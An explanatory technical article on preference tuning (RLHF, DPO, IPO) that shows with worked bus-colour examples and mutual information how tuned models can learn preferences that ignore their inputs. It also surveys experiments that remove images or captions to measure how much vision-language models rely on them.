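# Keeping preference-tuned models dependent on their inputs

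## Preference tuning and what it means for an output to depend on its input

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model, or a model that takes images as well as text, is adjusted using judgements about which of two responses is better. It follows pretraining on large amounts of text and usually instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to questions. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify, and a further kind of reinforcement learning trains models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

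Whether a response is good usually depends on the input. A summary has to match its article, and an answer about a photograph has to match the photograph. But preference tuning can teach a model that some responses score well whatever the input, so that its output depends on the input less than it should. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, use the term "unconditional preference" for the case where the model learns which responses to favour but overlooks the image. Stating the problem exactly requires some of the mathematics of preference tuning and a measure of how much an output depends on its input.

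### Inputs, responses and preference pairs

The conditioning input x is whatever the response should depend on: a prompt, an image, a source text, retrieved documents, or a combination of these. The response is y, and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives response y given input x.

A model is shown two similar photographs, one of a red bus and one of a blue bus. For each, it is asked "What colour is the bus?" and can answer only "red" or "blue". Before preference tuning, it answers "red" with probability 0.8 for the red bus and 0.2 for the blue bus, so it is right 80% of the time on either photograph.

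A preference pair is two responses to the same input, one labeled as preferred (y_w, for "winning") and the other as rejected (y_l, for "losing"). For the red bus, "red" is preferred over "blue", and for the blue bus it is the reverse.

People supplied the early preference labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy. Other models now do much of this judging. For the open model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored the candidate responses against rubrics. Both human and model judges see the input, so their labels carry information about it,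 but the tuned model may not learn to use that information.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison gives only an order, while an optimiser needs a number to push up. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

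P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new final layer, that takes an input and a response and returns a single number as its estimate of r(x, y). Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

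−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The quantity inside σ is the margin, which is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one for the same input. The loss depends on the rewards only through this margin, so adding 5 to the scores of both "red" and "blue" for the red-bus photograph leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. The InstructGPT team used this property to shift all its rewards by a constant so that the human-written demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

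The Bradley–Terry form is an assumption about how people choose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that it was developed as a model of matches between players, and that using it to compare pieces of text needs justification. The paper bases its justification on order consistency (roughly, that the learned scores rank responses correctly). It shows that Bradley–Terry rewards have this property and that other training objectives can have it too.

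Once there is a reward, the model can train to earn more of it. The model under training is the policy, π. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen earlier copy, normally the model as it stood when preference tuning began. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference tuning, looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

averaged over the training inputs. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of drift, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

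*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of text that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term, dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each input, of the average of

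log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The partition function Z(x) is the divisor that makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL( π ‖ π_r ) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π_r are identical, π_r is the best policy.

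For the red bus, suppose that "red" earns a reward of 1, "blue" earns 0, and β is 1. Then Z = 0.8 × e + 0.2 × 1, or about 2.37, and the best policy answers "red" with probability 0.8 × e / 2.37, or about 0.92. This sum has only two terms, but with free text it has one for every response the model could write, which is too many to compute. RLHF systems avoid the sum by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy a little at a time, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

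### DPO and the cancelling of Z(x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both the sampling loop and the separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This still contains the intractable sum. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same x:

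r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)
= [ β log( π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β log( π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + β log Z(x) ]
= β log( π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The same β log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and it drops out. What remains are probabilities that the two models can report directly. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π_r, and the difference into the reward-model loss, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

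−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The term β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if tuning has made the response more likely and negative if tuning has made it less likely.

The bus example matches the algebra. Tuning raised the probability of "red" from 0.8 to about 0.916, an implicit reward of log(0.916/0.8), or 0.135. It lowered the probability of "blue" from 0.2 to about 0.084, an implicit reward of −0.865. The true rewards were 1 and 0, so each implicit reward is too low by log Z, or 0.865, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is still 1.

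At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss falls whenever the margin grows, it can fall while both responses become less likely, if the rejected one drops faster. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of the method whose effects are still poorly understood.

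The cancellation depends on both responses sharing an input. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for models that take images. Their input is an image and a question, and the DPO loss still applies unchanged if both responses concern the same image. A loss that compares one response under two different images involves two partition functions, which need not be equal. For example, adding 3 to the rewards of both answers for the blue bus doesn't change which is preferred, but with β = 1 it multiplies that photograph's partition function Z by e³, about 20.

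In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was competitive with PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Lambert cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning did slightly better, but developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. In October 2026, the *Apertus 1.5* team applied DPO to models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model first on a fixed set of pairs and then online, with new responses in place of the stored ones. The 8-billion-parameter model went through only the online stage.

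### Measuring input dependence

None of these formulas measures how closely the finished model follows its input. Information theory has a standard quantity for that. Let X be an input drawn at random from some collection and Y the model's output. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures, in bits, how unpredictable the output is to someone who has not seen the input. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if two answers are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average unpredictability that remains once the input is known. The difference between them is the mutual information I(X;Y), and rearranging gives the identity

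H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

All the variety in a model's outputs thus comes from differences between inputs and variation among the responses to any one input. Mutual information is never negative and captures every form of statistical dependence, as a primer in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. It is also symmetric, so it also measures how much the answer reveals about the photograph.

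For the reference model, with the two photographs equally likely, "red" and "blue" each come up half the time overall, and H(Y) is 1 bit. For a single photograph the split is 0.8 to 0.2, so H(Y|X) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the remaining 0.28 bits. Other models of the same two photographs divide their variety differently:

| Model | Chance of "red", red bus | Chance of "red", blue bus | Total variety H(Y) | Variety within one input | Input dependence I(X;Y) |
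|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "red" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coin-flip model gives the most varied answers possible and ignores the photograph completely. Its answers to any one photograph would look like a healthy mixture, and the fault would show only when answers to different photographs were compared. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) found the same pattern in the written reasoning of language-model agents during reinforcement learning. The paper calls it "template collapse": the reasoning differs from one sample to the next but draws on the same templates whatever the problem. Developers who track only the entropy of responses to a given input, a common check on training, will miss it. The paper studied agent tasks rather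 than preference pairs, but the identity holds for any model.

When a model can give only two one-word answers, the entropy of its output is at most one bit, so the more its answers to the same input vary, the less they can depend on the input. The limit is much higher for long texts, so reasoning can vary widely for the same input and still depend strongly on that input. However, the mutual information between a real model's inputs and outputs has to be estimated, because there are too many possible texts to sum over.

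As the last row of the table shows, a model that always names the wrong colour depends on its input as fully as one that is always right, because mutual information does not measure correctness. The amount of mutual information also depends on the collection of inputs as well as the model. If nine photographs in ten showed the red bus, the unchanged reference model would score about 0.10 bits instead of 0.28.

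More dependence on the input is not always better. Researchers often test a model with an altered input, a version of the original with some part removed, degraded, edited or swapped. If a model is asked the color of a bus in a photograph, its answer should change when the bus is repainted, but not when the same bus is photographed in the rain or some pavement is cropped out. A reward model's judgment should also stay the same after irrelevant changes like these. Suppose a model answered "red" for a red bus in sunshine and "blue" for the same bus in the rain. If the two kinds of weather were equally common, its answers would carry one bit of information about the photograph, when they should carry none because the bus is red in both.

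## What preference losses leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses depend only on margins, so a low loss means that the model ranks the recorded pairs correctly, but not that it used the inputs to do so. This follows from the formulas alone, which also show how much input dependence can remain and which data would make a low loss imply that the model uses its inputs.

### A reward that ignores the input

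A response-only reward gives a response the same score under every input, so r(x₁, y) = r(x₂, y) for any inputs x₁ and x₂. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call this the prompt-free reward. They point out that a reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss while ignoring the prompts, because different training examples usually contain different responses.

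Suppose that no response in a dataset occurs in more than one pair. For a photograph of a red bus, annotators prefer "The bus is red" to "The bus is blue". For a photograph of a sleeping dog, they prefer "A dog is asleep" to "A cat is asleep". Now give every preferred response a reward of c/2 and every rejected response a reward of −c/2. This rule uses no information about the photographs, yet every margin equals c, and the loss on every pair is

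−log σ(c) = log(1 + e^(−c))

That is 0.69 when c is 0, 0.31 when c is 1, 0.05 when c is 3 and 0.007 when c is 5. It approaches zero as c grows.

The construction works for any set of preferences in which each response y appears under only one input, x(y). Let r*(x, y) be a reward that describes the annotators' preferences perfectly and depends on the input as it should, and define r(y) = r*(x(y), y). On the training data, r and r* give every response the same score, so they have the same loss. They differ only on input-response pairs that are not in the data, such as "The bus is red" under a photograph of a blue bus.

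A reward that depends only on the response can fit most preference data, because most responses appear with only one prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that annotators typically compare each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Full rankings, like those used to train InstructGPT, put each response into several pairs, but those pairs all share a prompt, so a response-only reward can still reproduce the ranking. The main exceptions are short answers such as "yes" or "red", which are right for some inputs and wrong for others.

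A table of memorised scores would be useless for new responses, but a network can also learn response-only features that generalise, such as length. If annotators usually prefer longer answers, rewarding length lowers the loss on new pairs too. Rewarding length also slows the learning of everything else. The gradient for each pair is weighted by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once length alone has produced a margin of 5, the pair has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence on training, including on whether the model learns to check the answer against the input. Mao and colleagues call this gradient saturation.

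This does not prove that a trained model will learn a response-only reward. A pretrained network already relates text to its context and may learn an input-dependent solution more easily, but the loss does not favour that solution.

### DPO and the margin at a single input

DPO has the same gap, because its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the implicit reward substituted in. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient for one pair, where m is the margin between the implicit rewards:

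−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

Every probability here is conditional on the same x, so no term compares the margin at x with the margin at another input x′. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Blindness in DPO* that, for models that receive an image and a helpful caption, nothing in the gradient favours a larger margin with the caption than without it. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, likewise describe the image in standard DPO as a static condition, and argue that DPO therefore often fails to penalise a model for ignoring it.

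The bus example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the training data contain only the red-bus photograph, with "red" preferred, and that training at β = 0.5 reaches a margin of 1. That fixes the probability of "red" for the red bus at 0.97. It puts no constraint on the blue bus, so both of these policies have the same loss:

| Policy after tuning | Chance of "red", red bus | Chance of "red", blue bus | DPO loss | Input dependence (bits) |
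|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for the blue bus stay as they were | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| "Red" gains the same margin for both buses | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The reference model's input dependence was 0.28 bits. Tuning nearly doubled it in one case and halved it in the other. Since the same weights process both photographs, an update for the red bus will usually change the answers for the blue bus too, but how it changes them depends on the network and the optimiser. Even with more photographs, the loss would not determine whether input dependence rises or falls if each photograph came with its own pair of responses.

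A check for this problem in a DPO model should compare margins rather than the implicit rewards of single responses. In the lower row of the table, the margin is 1 for both the red bus and the blue bus. The implicit reward of "red" is 0.09 for the red bus and 0.59 for the blue bus, a difference that comes entirely from Z(x) but could be mistaken for input dependence.

### What the reference model preserves

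Even a purely response-only reward does not make the policy ignore its input altogether. Putting r(y) into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z(x)

and x still enters through the reference model. Suppose "red" earns a bonus of 1 whatever the photograph shows. At β = 0.5, the bonus multiplies the odds of "red" by e², about 7.39:

- Red bus: 0.8 × 7.39 / (0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2) = 0.967
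- Blue bus: 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 0.649

Across the two photographs, "red" now comes up 80.8% of the time, so H(Y) is 0.706 bits. The average entropy for a single photograph is 0.572 bits, which leaves 0.134 bits of mutual information. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Chance of "red", red bus | Chance of "red", blue bus | Input dependence (bits) | Share of correct answers |
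|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.9998 | 0.00007 | 50% |

Once β falls below about 0.72, the model calls the blue bus red more often than not. At β = 0.1, which Ko and colleagues use in their own training, the model's output almost stops depending on the input.

Measured by the odds ratio, the photograph matters as much as it did in the reference model. The reference model's odds of "red" are 4 to 1 for the red bus and 1 to 4 for the blue bus, a ratio of 16. The bonus multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio is still 16 at every value of β. But at β = 0.1 the odds are about 88,000 to 1 for the red bus and 5,500 to 1 for the blue bus, so sampled answers would almost always be "red" for both.

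*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to explain why tuned models give less varied answers. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, while responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. The collapse is therefore a property of the correct optimum, so a better optimiser would not prevent it.

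The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because only r/β enters the formula. A bonus of 0.2 at β = 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 1 at β = 0.5.

A response-only reward can also increase input dependence if the reference model already favours one answer too strongly. Suppose it outputs "red" 99% of the time for the red bus and 90% of the time for the blue bus, so the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. With β = 1, a bonus of 3 for "blue" lowers the rates of "red" to 83% and 31% and raises the mutual information to 0.21 bits. A much larger bonus would make the model output "blue" for every input.

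### Deterministic labels and the role of β

These calculations take the size of the bonus as given, but in DPO, training determines the margin. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can assign that outcome a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β (written as τ in the paper).

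Small samples of human judgements are often unanimous, even though people rarely are. With one label per pair, every observed preference is either 0 or 1, so a response that 80% of annotators would prefer has an 80% chance of appearing to be preferred by all of them.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair. If the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response, every global minimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins, for any β above zero. They conclude that β can slow the margins' growth but cannot change their limit. Some of these minima put nearly all the probability on responses that never appeared in training.

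So when labels are deterministic, β does not keep the optimal policy near the reference model. A response-only margin d multiplies the odds of "red" by e^(d/β) for both buses, and as d grows, the mutual information between input and response goes to zero at every β. A larger β only increases the margin needed for the same collapse. The near-total collapse in the last row of the table takes a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 and a margin of 5 at β = 0.5. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows from 1 to 5, though more and more slowly.

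It is unclear how far real training goes in this direction. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO only on toy problems with no input and three or four possible responses. In one of them, where one response beat both others, DPO converged on that response at every β they tried, over 18,000 training steps. Language models share parameters across responses, and developers usually stop training long before the margins become extreme. When training stops early, β does matter, because it affects how far the policy has moved by then.

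The value of β also matters when annotators disagree. If many annotators judge the same pair and split 80 to 20, the loss is lowest at a finite margin of log 4, or about 1.39. The odds of the preferred response over the other then change by a factor of 16 at β = 0.5 and about a million at β = 0.1.

RLHF with a separate reward model has some protection that DPO lacks. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models trained on 0-or-1 preferences tend to underfit them in practice, partly because developers regularise them. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has a real effect. Their own alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. It trains the quantity

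log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

towards a fixed target of 1/(2β), so the policy stays at a finite distance from the reference model even when every label agrees.

IPO keeps the margins finite, which limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause. Its target is the same number for every pair, and a response-only solution can meet it exactly if each pair has its own input. If "red" moves by the target amount for both buses at β = 0.1, the model still outputs "red" for the blue bus 97% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.009 bits. Fisch and colleagues train the policy's margins to match those of a separate reward model, which also keeps them finite. But if that reward model ignores the input, the policy will copy its margins.

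### Opposite labels for the same two responses

The response-only solution fails when the same two responses appear under two inputs with opposite labels. The original bus data are like this, since "red" beats "blue" for one photograph and loses for the other. A response-only reward has to give "red" the same margin d over "blue" in both cases, so its total loss on the two pairs is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = log( 2 + e^d + e^(−d) )

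The total loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. At d = 3 it is 3.10. A reward that uses the photograph can favour "red" for the red bus and "blue" for the blue bus, each by a margin of 3, for a total loss of 0.10.

The gradients also change. At d = 0, the two pairs push the response-only margin equally in opposite directions and cancel out. If d moves away from zero, the pair that d ranks wrongly gets the larger weight and pushes d back. Only a difference between the two margins can lower the loss.

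Longer loops of preferences have the same effect. Suppose "red" beats "blue" under one input, "blue" beats "green" under another, and "green" beats "red" under a third. Margins that depend only on the responses add up to zero around this loop, so, because the loss is convex, the total loss on the three pairs is at least 3 log 2.

This protection depends on how evenly the labels are split. If nine labels in ten favour "red", a response-only margin of log 9 reduces the average loss per pair to 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The protection is also weak if only a few pairs in a large dataset have a reversed partner, because ignoring the input on those pairs adds very little to the overall loss.

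Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, take a much stronger condition from causal inference. Their positivity assumption requires every combination of a prompt and two responses to have some chance of appearing in the data. If the labels also reflect real preferences, and no hidden factor influences both the labels and the choice of texts, the data determine the reward difference between any two responses under any prompt. They note that these assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. No collection of free text could cover every combination, so they also offer a weaker version that concerns features rather than exact texts. Learning how concise a summary should be compared with a story, for example, would require summaries and stories at every level of conciseness.

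One of their experiments shows what can happen without such coverage. They gave reward models an objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, as part of the input. In the most extreme training set, one type of prompt always came with the helpfulness objective and the other always with harmlessness, so the models could fit the data without separating the effect of the objective from that of the prompt. When the researchers swapped the objectives, accuracy fell to just under 55%, close to chance. It improved as they added more mismatched examples to the training data.

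Opposite labels rule out a margin that is the same for both inputs, but they do not ensure that the model uses the right part of the input. If the red bus always appeared in sunshine and the blue bus always in rain, a model could satisfy both labels by relying on the weather. Deng and colleagues try to prevent this in their paired training by editing only the detail that decides the label.

A loss floor also does not guarantee that training will find an input-dependent solution. Mao and colleagues took pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, and added copies with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt ended with an added request for the shortest or longest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected response the better one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. Its margins still came mostly from the response-only part, and that part favoured the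 responses the original annotators had rejected. The model averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 52.0 for a model trained only on original pairs. Mao and colleagues attribute this to length, which was enough to predict the preferences in the added pairs and easier to learn than the original preferences.

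## Tests that take the input away

Preference losses do not determine whether a tuned model uses its input, so researchers have to test this by experiment, most directly by removing the input. Removing it during training tests whether the model learned anything from it, while removing it at test time tests whether the finished model needs it. The two tests can give opposite results for the same model.

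### Training without the images

Wang and colleagues ran an early experiment of the first kind in 2024. They used DPO to tune Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of responses from 12 such models. They did this once with the complete pairs and once with every image deleted. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about photographs, with GPT-4 scoring each answer from zero to six. The version tuned without images scored about the same or slightly better. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO had learned preferences between texts and neglected the images.

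The similar scores are weak evidence because DPO itself improved the model so little. It raised the average score from 2.11 to 2.28, a total of about 16 points over 96 answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2, the standard error of the average is 0.2, which is larger than the whole gain. With that much noise, the test can't show whether the images contributed half of the improvement or none of it. On the team's second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the average from 2.19 to 2.14.

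Even a precise version of this result would not show that the tuned model ignores images when it answers. The closest later experiment makes this clear, although it used reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead of preference pairs. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on geometry problems under four conditions, with three runs of each. The model received the real figure, a text derived from the figure, a plain gray canvas or no image at all. They then tested every version with and without the real figures. Adding their reported gains to the starting scores gives these accuracies:

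| Training | Accuracy with figures | Accuracy without figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.107 |
| Real figures | 0.413 | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| Text derived from figures | 0.346 | 0.105 | 0.241 |
| Gray canvas | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| No image | 0.312 | 0.112 | 0.200 |

Training without visual information produced more than half the gain of training with real figures. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of that gain. Yet the models trained this way depended on the figures at test time more than the starting model did, as the last column shows. They may have become better at using facts that only the figure supplies. Better answer formatting can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the gain also remained on questions where the starting model already gave a readable answer.

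These gains depend on how much the rest of the training example reveals about the answer. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) trained models on physics problems with the images hidden and found that the gains shrank as more of the question text was deleted, falling to near zero on two physics benchmarks when all of it was removed. Ye and colleagues also built questions about coordinate plots that a model could almost never answer without the plot. Thirty steps of training with real images raised accuracy on new plots from 0.425 to 0.740, while training on gray canvases produced almost none of that gain. If the wording of the Silkie pairs usually reveals the better response, the similar scores in the 2024 experiment may therefore be due to those pairs as much as to DPO.

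### Contextual Preference Gain

A benchmark score is an indirect way to find out whether a learned preference depends on the input. Ko and colleagues measure the preference itself. Their Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is the margin with some piece of context minus the margin without it:

CPG(x, x′) = m(x) − m(x′)

Here m is the implicit-reward margin, x is the full input, and x′ is the same input with the context removed. If the margin in favour of the accurate description is 1.2 with the context and 1.1 without it, the model's CPG is 0.1.

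They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model with DPO and with two variants, SimPO (which needs no reference model) and RDPO (which corrects for response length). Each training example had an image, a question, a helpful caption and two responses, one of which mentioned something not in the image. They then removed the caption from 2,000 of these examples and recalculated the margins. For all three methods, CPG values clustered tightly around zero. In a separate comparison of several models, those with higher CPG hallucinated less on Object HalBench and AMBER, two benchmarks that measure invented content in image descriptions.

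The test removed the caption but kept the image, so it does not measure whether the models ignore images. A model that read the photograph perfectly could still have a CPG close to zero, because it would gain little from a caption that repeated what the photograph shows.

CPG also compares the tuned model with its reference model. Let g be the amount by which the caption raises the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Substituting the definition of the implicit reward gives

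CPG = β ( g_policy − g_reference )

A CPG of zero means that tuning did not change the caption's influence on this choice. Suppose the reference model gives odds of 4 to 1 for "red" when it receives only the photograph of the red bus, and 16 to 1 when it also receives the caption "a red bus". Tuning then multiplies both odds by 7.39, as the response-only bonus did at β = 0.5, which raises them to about 30 to 1 and 118 to 1. The margin is 1 in both cases, so CPG is zero, but the caption still quadruples the odds.

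The factor β also makes the values look small. At β = 0.1, a CPG of 0.1 means that tuning multiplied the caption's effect on the odds by 2.7. The near-zero values still support the narrower claim that DPO does not teach a model to make more use of the caption, but they don't show how well the model used it before tuning.

The correlation between CPG and hallucination may not be causal, because models that differ in CPG can also differ in their training data and methods, and either could change both quantities. For instance, better preference pairs might teach a model to read captions and separately discourage it from inventing objects. Ko and colleagues also trained a model to raise its CPG, which tests causation more directly.

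### Questions about images that were never supplied

Researchers can remove the input at test time without access to a model's weights, so they can run this test on commercial systems. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, license plates and floor plans, and sent them to models with no image attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest at the end of 2025. On average, more than 60% of the time, the models described visual details without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any uncertainty, which the paper calls a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the number of a Texas license plate without having received a photograph. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of the models.

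Weaker models behave similarly and have been tested on more examples. Miah and Haque (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates between 57% and 75% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested Qwen2.5-VL with both blank and mismatched images and found a rate of 45% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 28% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

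A mirage rate measures whether a model detects that an image is missing. That matters a great deal if a patient's scan fails to upload, but a model that invents missing images could still read real ones carefully. Comparing benchmark scores with and without the images gives better evidence of how much a model relies on them. Across four leading models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that models without images kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10%. Evidently, a model can get much of its score on this test from the wording of the questions.

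The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. But guessing at random would score 20%. Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

retention = ( accuracy without image − c ) / ( accuracy with image − c )

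By this measure GPT-5.1 kept about 52%. The correction can change how benchmarks compare. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, uncorrected retention was 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics. After correction, it was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse.

Asadi and colleagues also tried to isolate the questions that require vision by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the filter disproportionately kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. This would make the models' vision look worse than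 it is.

Results from other benchmarks vary so widely that no single retention figure describes a model. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on visual problems kept nearly 94% of their performance without the images. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, blank images raised the score from 61.9% to 65.4%. By contrast, the geometry model that Ye and colleagues trained on real figures kept only a quarter of its accuracy without them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose questions are generated from the images. Removing the image lowered open models' scores on the basic version of those questions by 34 to 61 percentage points. Like mutual information, retention depends on the collection of inputs as well as the model.

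### Habits from before preference tuning

The commercial models in these tests had gone through several stages of training, and it is impossible to tell from their answers which stage led them to respond without an image. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that it was the joint training on images and text, because a model that starts with strong language skills may find the answer from the question alone and so learn little from the image.

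Ahmed and colleagues derive how much supervised training penalises a model for ignoring its input. The model learns to predict a known answer A from a question Q and an image V. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly I(A;V|Q), the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the question asks what colour a bus is. If half of the buses in the training photographs are red and half are blue, ignoring the photograph raises the average loss by 1 bit per question. If nine in ten are red and the rest are blue, it raises the loss by only 0.47 bits. The penalty is therefore small when the answer is easy to guess from the question.

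Experiments show that supervised training alone can strengthen a model's habit of answering when the image doesn't support an answer. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with matching images and correct answers, without any preference pairs, raised its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images from 45% to 96%. The image supported the answer in every training example, so none called for declining to answer.

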